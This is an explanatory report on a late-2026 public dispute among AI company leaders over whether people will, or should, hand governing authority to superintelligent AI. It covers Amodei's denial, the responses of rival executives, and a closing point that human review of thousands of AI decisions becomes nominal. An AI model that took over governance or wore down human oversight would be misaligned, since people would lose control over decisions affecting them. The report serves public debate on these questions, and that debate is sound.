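In November 2026 the leaders of rival AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should give to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, citing people familiar with internal discussions, that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely give authority to superintelligent systems. They reasoned that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compared this to self-driving cars, which people should prefer once statistics show that they are safer.

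Two weeks earlier, Teslo (2026) described a more resigned version in *Handing over humanity*. A person building AI at a large company told Teslo that rule by an AI, hopefully benevolent, was not his preferred outcome. But he saw no other option after superintelligence, and he thought it much better than everyone dying.

Leaders of other companies rejected the idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and on November 30 he proposed limits on superintelligence. Mills noted that Elon Musk, by contrast, again predicted that people would become like pet Labradors.

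Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, calls the expectation that AI will take over from humans the "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports an October lecture in which he said that people in the industry share this expectation because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He said he despised it, and argued against it by pointing out that believers would have expected today's AI to cause much more unemployment than it has. He admitted he could be wrong, and said that many basic principles of liberalism might have to go if companies run by AI began to outcompete those run by people. Ball published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), as his own view and not OpenAI's. In 2024 he had thought that augmenting the brain was probably the only way to keep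 up with AI. He now hoped that people would use AI to become "not a transhuman, but a man expanded".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to the Axios report the same day. He wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He argued that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and thought the latter clearly desirable in many cases. He also wrote that companies might need to slow down in some situations, including when AI builds more powerful AI without enough human supervision.

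Amodei also accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. He said they repeated slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with Amodei.

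Axios stood by its report, which had cited several of Amodei's earlier remarks. In February, for example, he said that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his post didn't address the earlier remarks. Those remarks don't necessarily contradict the post, since an AI can make a life-critical decision in an operating theater without governing anyone.

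Amodei and his critics all say that people should govern. They disagree partly about who is sincere, and they are competitors. Governing is also hard to separate from finishing tasks, because much of it consists of tasks such as drafting rules and deciding who qualifies for a benefit. An official who had to approve 10,000 AI-written benefit decisions in an eight-hour day would have less than three seconds for each.
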